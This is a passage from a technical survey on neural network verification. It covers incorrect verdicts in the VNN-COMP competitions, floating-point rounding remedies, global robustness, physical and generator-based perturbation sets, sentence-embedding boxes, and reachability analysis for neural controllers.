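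- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 19 of 20 false properties on vision transformers and all ten on one tanh network. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with its solver, but the cause remains unknown.

PyRAT returned no false proofs, but it could not run the vision transformers, so it had fewer chances to return one.

The average-pooling error shows that comparing verifiers with each other can miss errors in code they share. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on the wrong answer because they shared a library, which SuperSimple, the competition's baseline, also uses.

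The competition now includes its own version of SoundnessBench. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every property had a counterexample that year, so any "proved" verdict probably indicated a bug. In 2026 the benchmark seems to have included both true and false properties, since five tools each proved 14 of its 60 properties without contradiction. SAT ReLU, which is built from 3-SAT formulas, also has known answers, with 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas.

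### Incorrect results in 2026

Ladner and colleagues list these incorrect results for the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026:

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | sheared digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
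| SobolBox | 2 | image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The list counts both false proofs and cases where a tool correctly reported a violation but did not supply a valid input to demonstrate it. Agate received no credit for any violation because a last-minute bug in the code that prepares its counterexamples made them invalid, so its 955 entries are weak evidence that its proofs were wrong.

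Without Agate, 180 entries remain, compared with about 24,100 verdicts that counted as correct, an error rate of about 0.7%. The true rate of false verdicts could be lower, because some of the 180 may only be missing counterexamples, or higher, because a false proof usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Vibecheck, PyRAT, Bright, NNV and n2v had no entries.

ACT's ten entries are another reason to be careful with its vision-transformer results. It has a useful safeguard that runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the resulting values lie within the computed bounds. This can reveal errors, but passing the check does not show that the bounds are correct for every input.

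### When is a counterexample valid?

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but that run also involves rounding. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that slightly missed the stated conditions, but this tolerance can change the problem.

Suppose class A scores 2.0001 in the example network. B's score never exceeds 2 on the square, so A always wins. But if inputs may exceed their limits by 0.0001, the input (1.0001, 0) gives B a score of 2.0002, and B wins. One tool could then return "proved" and another "violated", and both would count as correct.

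The 2026 rules require every input to lie within its limits exactly. The organisers then run the network with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running neural networks, and check the outputs:

- If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. Any tool that returned "proved" receives a penalty.
- If the outputs miss a violation by no more than 10^-4, the tool still receives full points, but tools that returned "proved" receive no penalty.

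For example, if A scores 2.00005, the input (1, 0) falls into the second group because B loses by only 0.00005. The rule avoids penalizing one tool for small rounding differences or another for a correct proof.

One fixed program makes the check repeatable, but it cannot settle borderline cases for every implementation. When the margin is smaller than the rounding error, one program may compute a positive margin and another a negative one, and each result is correct for the program that produced it. Exact arithmetic also gives a definite answer, but that answer may differ from what the program in use computes.

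### What the remedies fix

No single remedy covers the verifier's rounding, the running network's rounding and programming errors.

| Remedy | Rounding in the verifier | Rounding in the running network | Errors in the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward rounding | solved | solved only if the bounds allow for it | not solved |
| Safety margin | solved if the margin exceeds a proven error bound | solved on the same condition | not solved |
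| Rounding to a fixed grid | solved if the verifier uses the same grid | solved | not solved |
| Machine-checked proofs | solved if the checker is exact | not solved | mostly solved |

A verifier that uses **outward rounding** rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the bounds always contain the exact result. According to its developers' description in the competition report, PyRAT is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. They do not extend this claim to GPUs, which PyRAT uses for large networks. Keeping the guarantee may therefore mean giving up the speed that large networks require.

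Covering the running network takes a further allowance for its own errors. For a weighted sum of n inputs, added in any order, the rounding error is at most

n·u·S

where S is the sum of the absolute values of the products, and u is about 6 × 10^-8 for 32-bit numbers. Take a neuron with 784 inputs, all equal to 1, and weights of average size 0.5. Then S is 392 and the allowance is about 0.018. A perturbation of ε = 0.1 can already move this sum by 39 in either direction, so the extra width hardly matters in the first layer, though it accumulates through later ones.

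The allowance also exposes the switch described earlier. For the sum of 16,777,216, 1 and -16,777,216, the allowance is about 6, so the range becomes roughly [-5, 7]. Because this range includes both 0 and 1, a verifier would probably return "unknown" instead of a false proof.

The formula covers only programs that compute the sum directly with the stated precision. Jia and Rinard note that DeepZ and DeepPoly account for rounding in direct calculations, but that Winograd convolution or a less precise number format would invalidate the guarantee or require a new analysis. If the program rounded every step to bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight binary digits, the allowance for the neuron above would be about 1,200, three times the largest value the sum can have. Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations a verifier's guarantees cover.

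The verifier can allow for rounding errors by requiring the margin to exceed some positive number δ instead of zero. This takes almost no extra computation and loses only borderline proofs. If δ is larger than a proven bound on the combined errors of the verifier and the running network, rounding errors can't invalidate the proof. A δ based on typical errors protects against most accidental failures, but not against a network designed to magnify its errors. Jia and Rinard reject proving robustness at ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for ε = 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the error is that small.

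A developer can make the verifier and the running program compute exactly the same results by restricting the network's weights and neuron values to a fixed grid. For example, if they are all multiples of 1/16, every product and every exact sum is a multiple of 1/256. If the rounding error in a computed sum stays below 1/512, rounding that sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact result, whatever the order of the additions. This requires changing the network, which may reduce its accuracy. Such networks can also be hard to verify, as the traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights were in 2026.

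Jia and Rinard also consider exact fractions, but expect them to be too slow. The result would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which common software libraries do not offer.

**Machine-checked proofs.** A verifier can record why each "proved" verdict holds, so a much simpler program can check the reasoning. For the example network with A's score at 2.5, the record could list the three cases from the earlier branch-and-bound proof, each with an inequality showing that y is at most 2.

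The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole square, that each inequality is valid, and that y stays below 2.5. It can use exact fractions and does not depend on how the verifier found the cases. A mistake in the search can therefore waste time but cannot make the checker accept a false proof.

The record needs an entry for every case, so it can become very large when branch and bound produces millions of cases. The complexity results suggest that some robust networks may not have any short proof. Zhou and colleagues add that existing proof-producing methods work only with particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal for the competition is to require such a proof for every "proved" verdict.

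A checker also cannot detect whether the property it receives is the one the user meant. Until 2026, each competition team had to write its own code for reading property files, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. The new format, VNN-LIB 2.0, has a formal grammar and shared parsing software, which make misreadings less likely, but a user can still write the wrong property.

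## What a correct robustness proof leaves out

Choosing the right property to prove is often harder than proving it. A typical robustness proof covers small changes to one input during one run of the network. A system in use receives untested inputs under conditions that nobody has described mathematically, and its decisions may affect its later inputs.

### Inputs that nobody checked

A local proof covers the perturbation set around one input. The normal CIFAR-10 network from the training section has such proofs for about two thirds of the test images at ε = 2/255, but a new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of those sets. A similar share of new photographs could probably be proved robust, but that estimate fails if they differ systematically from the test images.

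A system could instead run a verifier on every input it receives, if time allowed. A proof would then show only that nearby inputs get the same decision as the input received, not that the decision is right, because nobody has supplied the correct class.

Global robustness is a property of the whole input space. The obvious definition requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class, but no useful classifier can satisfy it. If we move from an input in one class to an input in another in steps shorter than ε, the class must change at some step. In the example network with A's score at 1.5, the class is A at (0.74, 0), where y = 1.48, and B at (0.76, 0), where y = 1.52.

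*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) avoids this problem by exempting inputs that the network classifies with low confidence, where confidence is the softmax probability of the winning class. A network has the property for a radius ε and a threshold τ if every input x classified with confidence above τ gets the same class as all inputs within ε of x. Inputs close to a decision boundary usually have low confidence, so they no longer make the property impossible to satisfy.

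This version is asymmetric, because only one of the two inputs needs high confidence. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, propose a weaker, symmetric version, which forbids a change of class only when confidence is above τ at both inputs. The symmetric version suits systems that pass low-confidence decisions to a person.

With two classes, a confidence above τ means that the winning class leads by more than ln(τ/(1 - τ)), which is about 0.405 for τ = 0.6. The example network has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the input must change by more than 0.2 to move from a confident decision to any decision for the other class, and by more than 0.4 to move to a confident one. The asymmetric version therefore holds on the whole square for ε = 0.2, and the symmetric version for ε = 0.4.

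A high threshold can make the guarantee empty. In this network, B never leads A by more than 0.5, so confidence in B never exceeds 62%. With τ = 0.7, no input in class B counts as confident, so the symmetric version holds for every ε. With τ = 0.85, no input in either class counts as confident, so both versions hold without restricting the network.

### Tracking two runs together

Checking a pair of inputs means comparing two runs of the network, and enclosing each run separately is too imprecise. Athavale and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has the same weights as the example network and inputs between 0 and 1. Two runs on the same input give identical outputs. But each run's zonotope has its own error term for the unstable neuron, so subtracting one zonotope from the other gives a range of -1 to 1 for the difference.

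Their verifier, TwoSafe, carries a third zonotope that encloses the difference between the runs. For one input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, it starts with:

- first run: x = 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e2
- second run: x' = 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e3
- difference: x - x' = 0.05·e2 - 0.05·e3

The shared factor e1 moves both inputs together, while e2 and e3 move them apart by at most 0.1. These formulas describe exactly the allowed pairs.

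An affine layer multiplies the difference between its two inputs by its weights, and the biases cancel. At a ReLU, the difference between the two outputs lies between zero and the difference between the two inputs. A small difference therefore stays small at that neuron, even if the neuron's own range is wide.

At the output, TwoSafe uses a linear program for each pair of classes to look for factors at which the first run confidently chooses one class and the second confidently chooses the other. If it finds none for any pair, the property holds. Otherwise it checks whether the factors it found give a real counterexample, and if not, it splits the range of one factor and tries again. Splitting e1 at zero gives the input ranges [0, 0.55] and [0.45, 1], which overlap enough to keep every pair of close inputs, such as 0.49 and 0.51, together in at least one range. Cutting the input range at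 0.5 would be unsound, because that pair would belong to neither half.

The earlier verifier for confidence-based robustness handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. The table shows some of TwoSafe's results, with a limit of two hours per problem.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier (LHC) | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | proved, 58 s |
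| Particle classifier (LHC) | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | proved, 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| Activity recognition (HAR) | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.4 s | proved, 11 s |
| Activity recognition (HAR) | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | violated, 11 s |
| Activity recognition (HAR) | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | proved, 11 s |

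The strongest result is for the activity-recognition network, which uses a wearable device's sensors to detect whether someone is walking or standing. Its proofs cover the entire normalised input space, and ε = 0.01 is 1/200 of each input's range. Its training penalised large weights, which tends to make verification easier.

The ACAS Xu result is weaker than "global" suggests. Three of the five inputs vary over only a small part of their range, so the proof covers only one region of possible encounters. TwoSafe also found no input in that region where the network's confidence exceeds the threshold, so the guarantee may not apply to any input. It did find such inputs for the other networks.

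Local verifiers can handle far larger networks than these. Other researchers are trying to narrow the gap. For example, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) adapts branch and bound to pairs of inputs.

A global property can also be too strict, because most points in an image classifier's input space are meaningless noise. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) includes such inputs in its definition because there is generally no formal description of the meaningful ones. A violation may therefore involve two inputs that would never occur. A network can also satisfy the property while misclassifying a whole region of realistic inputs with high confidence.

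### Changes that an ε-box misses

The usual perturbation set lets every pixel change independently by up to ε, which fits electronic noise much better than movement. If the camera shifts a photograph with a sharp edge between black (0) and white (1) by one pixel, the pixels along the edge change by 1. A set that includes the shifted picture therefore needs ε = 1, and that set contains every possible image. The CIFAR-10 proofs described earlier used an ε of at most 8/255, or about 0.03.

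Enlarging the box soon makes the property undesirable. Every image is within 0.5 of a uniform grey one, so at ε = 0.5 the boxes around a cat and a dog both contain the same grey image, and no network can classify both animals correctly and be robust around both. More generally, if a box contains an image whose correct class differs from that of the centre, proving the property proves that the network misclassifies that image.

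Researchers can instead define the perturbation set by a physical change. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, did this with Airbus for a prototype that sorts 32×32 greyscale images into aircraft, vehicles, people and images with no object. It has about 8,000 ReLUs and classifies 85.3% of the test images correctly. They studied three kinds of change:

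- **Noise:** the usual ε-box.
- **Brightness:** every pixel changes by the same amount b, which is at most β in either direction.
- **Contrast:** every pixel's distance from a fixed grey level is multiplied by the same number c.

To verify robustness to brightness changes, researchers add a layer in front of the network. This layer holds the image fixed and adds one new input, b, to every pixel. An ordinary verifier can then bound the output as b varies. The same layer can combine brightness with noise, because it only adds numbers. Contrast multiplies the image by c, so combining it with noise would multiply two varying quantities, which most verifiers do not support.

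The network was much less robust to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. This follows partly from the definitions, because every brightness change of up to 0.1 lies inside the noise box with ε = 0.1. A network that is robust to that much noise is therefore also robust to that much change in brightness. The same is true of contrast changes of up to 10%. The comparison still matters to Airbus, because engineers can reduce sensor noise but cannot control the light outdoors.

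Running the verifier for every combination of ε and β would have been slow. A counterexample in a small perturbation set also lies in any larger set that contains it, and a proof for the larger set covers the smaller one. Elboher and colleagues used this to infer 59% of the noise and brightness results without running the verifier. Even so, the analysis of 48 of the 1,145 correctly classified images did not finish within the limit of 80 hours per image. None of the three perturbation sets includes rain, shadows or an unfamiliar airport, and the researchers call the possible operating conditions "almost endless".

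### Moving the camera

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, define the set by the camera's position and angle. If the scene is flat, like a runway or a road sign, geometry gives an exact formula for where each point appears after the camera moves. The method has three steps:

1. It writes each pixel's brightness as a function of the camera's movement.
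2. It fits straight lines above and below that function at sampled positions, then uses a Lipschitz search to find how far the lines must shift to be valid everywhere. The constant K comes from a formula, not from the samples.
3. It passes the lines to a verifier. All of them depend on the same movement, so the pixels cannot vary independently as they do in an ε-box.

The team tested a network that decides whether a runway is visible. They could certify only 16% of the test images for camera shifts up to 10 cm, and 1% for rotations up to 1°. The network may be robust on some of the other images even though the team couldn't prove it. But nobody had trained it for robustness, so it could fail on many of them.

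The certified share falls quickly as the range of movement grows. On MNIST digits it was 76% for sideways turns of up to 1°, 25% for turns of up to 5° and zero at 10°. The results also depend on how the method fills in scenery outside the original picture. For CIFAR-10 photographs and turns of up to 2.5°, the certified share was 34% with black filling and 42% with a mirror image of the nearby pixels. The formula assumes that nothing blocks the view of the flat scene.

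The verification competition's camera benchmark, MetaRoom, uses far smaller movements. Its networks recognise 20 kinds of indoor object, and Ladner and colleagues give typical perturbations as a shift of 10^-5 m (a hundredth of a millimetre) and a rotation of 0.00025°. The benchmark gives the verifier only the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement. The resulting box loses the link between pixels that Durand and colleagues keep, so it contains many images that no camera position produces. A proof on this benchmark is correct, but it covers movements smaller than the error in mounting a real camera.

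*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) considers more realistic movements for camera-guided robots, with shifts of up to 1 mm and rotations of up to 1° along each axis. But it relies on conformal inference over randomly drawn camera positions, so its guarantee does not cover every position.

### Letting a generator define the set

Some changes, such as a different style of handwriting, have no convenient formula, but a generative model can learn them from examples. The competition's sheared-digits benchmark joins a generator and an MNIST classifier into a single network. The generator takes an image and a few numbers that describe how to slant it, and the perturbation set is a small ball of those numbers. A proof shows that the classifier correctly classifies every image the generator produces from that ball.

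When a generator defines the perturbation set, the set is only as good as the generator. If the generator never produces a certain kind of slant, the proof does not cover that slant. If the generator distorts a 7 until it looks like a 1, the property still requires the classifier to call the image a 7. People can inspect samples of the generated images, but like any test by sampling, this can miss problems.

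### Boxes around sentences

Text has no small changes in the sense of an ε-box, because there is nothing halfway between two words. Verifiers therefore work with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to sentences. The safeNLP benchmark applies this to two safety tasks, recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and recognising certain medical questions. Its makers created each perturbation set in four steps:

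1. They took a sentence from the dataset.
2. They made variations that should keep its meaning, by changing letters and words and by asking a language model for paraphrases.
3. They converted all the versions to embeddings with 30 numbers each.
4. They took the smallest box that contains those embeddings.

The verifier must prove that a small classifier assigns the right class to every point in the box. This classifier is only the last part of the system, and the proof does not cover the much larger model that turns sentences into embeddings.

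*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between regions of numbers and the meanings of sentences. This gap causes three problems.

Most points in a box do not correspond to any sentence. A counterexample at such a point may be impossible to produce by typing, and most of the work in a proof goes into checking inputs that cannot occur.

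A box can also miss valid paraphrases. People can ask whether a chatbot is human in countless ways, and a new wording may have an embedding outside every verified box. Casadio and colleagues found that smaller boxes are easier to verify but contain fewer of the new sentences that the proof was supposed to cover. Missed paraphrases matter for legal duties such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, because the duty applies however the user phrases the question.

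Finally, a box may contain a sentence that means something different from the original. In one of their examples, a language model paraphrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the box includes this paraphrase, a correct proof that every point in the box gets the original sentence's label guarantees that the classifier mislabels the paraphrase.

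The shape of the box makes this problem worse. In two dimensions, the smallest upright box around paraphrases at (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), which may belong to unrelated sentences. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners. Casadio and colleagues rotate the boxes to fit the paraphrases more closely, and filter out bad paraphrases using human judgement and measures of similarity. Boxes built from paraphrases were easier to verify and covered new sentences better than ε-boxes around single embeddings. These remedies reduce the embedding gap, but nobody can list the sentences inside a box, because the embedding function has no inverse.

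### When outputs affect later inputs

A network that steers a machine runs many times, and each command changes the state it sees next. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, describe one time step as

next state = x + δ·(F(x) + u(x) + d)

where x is the current state, F describes how the machine moves by itself, u is the network's command, d is an outside disturbance and δ is the length of the step. If Φ stands for this whole calculation and R(k) is the enclosure after k steps, the analysis repeats

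R(k+1) = an enclosure of Φ(R(k))

Each step therefore starts from a set that already contains unreachable states and adds more. This excess can grow quickly even in a simple system. In one example, the next state is x - 0.5·u(x), where the network computes u(x) = max(0, x) - max(0, -x). Since u(x) always equals x, the state halves at every step. If x starts between -1 and 1, the true range after ten steps is about ±0.001.

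Interval analysis treats x and u(x) as unrelated. If x lies between -w and w, so does u(x), and the next state appears to lie between -1.5·w and 1.5·w. The enclosure grows by half at every step, reaching about ±58 after ten. With the DeepZ zonotope rule, the enclosure shrinks by a quarter at every step, reaching ±0.056 after ten. Both enclosures are correct, but the interval enclosure suggests that the machine is out of control when it is actually settling down.

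Xie and Alanwar measured this effect on an oscillator whose damping depends on a sigmoid function, a building block of many neural controllers. They ran the same analysis with degree-4 Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials. The Taylor enclosure was 2.7 times as large as the Chebyshev one at step 17, 7.8 times as large at step 20, and 30 times as large at step 21. At step 22, the Taylor calculation no longer gave a usable number. The Chebyshev enclosure stayed close to the simulated states for all 100 steps.

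The two methods were less different than this suggests, because Xie and Alanwar chose a set of starting states that only the Chebyshev version could handle. For oscillators of this type, the largest starting set that version could handle was only 9–16% wider than the largest for Taylor polynomials. That difference changed the result from "unknown" to "proved", even though the system was safe in both cases. A slightly looser enclosure may work almost as well for a few steps and then fail completely.

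More precise methods can slow this growth, but Akinwande and colleagues note that they scale poorly to larger systems. Their method, FaBRIC, combines the forward calculation with a backward one that starts from the goal and the unsafe states, so neither has to cover the whole analysis.

Even a tight enclosure depends on the model of the machine. If F leaves out a worn brake or d is too small for a strong wind, the proof covers a different machine from the one in use. The proof also covers only a limited number of steps. In the work by Xie and Alanwar, it applies only at the end of each step unless a further calculation encloses the motion in between.

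Proving the network robust at every step would not replace this analysis, because a controller can make the same decision under all small input changes and still steer into a wall. One wrong decision also does not necessarily cause a crash, since the controller may have time to correct it.

### Where a narrow property can be enough

Defenders of verification can reply that many of these objections are about images and text, where nobody can describe the relevant inputs precisely. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, by contrast, take only a few quantities as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, so engineers can specify a range of encounters and state which advice would be wrong in all of them.

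A proof of such a property is much more informative than one about a box of pixel values. It covers a region of encounters whose points have a physical meaning, not just the area around one test example. The requirement also comes from knowledge of flying, so a network cannot satisfy it by being consistently wrong. For example, the discovery that three networks broke the rule for head-on approaches gave engineers something they could act on.

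Small networks can also protect larger systems. The safeNLP team suggests using verified classifiers to screen messages before a chatbot answers them. This is a weaker case than ACAS Xu because such a filter still depends on an unverified embedding, but a proof could rule out some of the filter's own failures.

The ACAS Xu properties also leave gaps. There are only ten, and the competition checks six of them on one network each. Each property concerns a single piece of advice. To prove that two aircraft never collide, a verifier would need to model how both aircraft move and how the pilots respond, and follow the advice through every step of the encounter.
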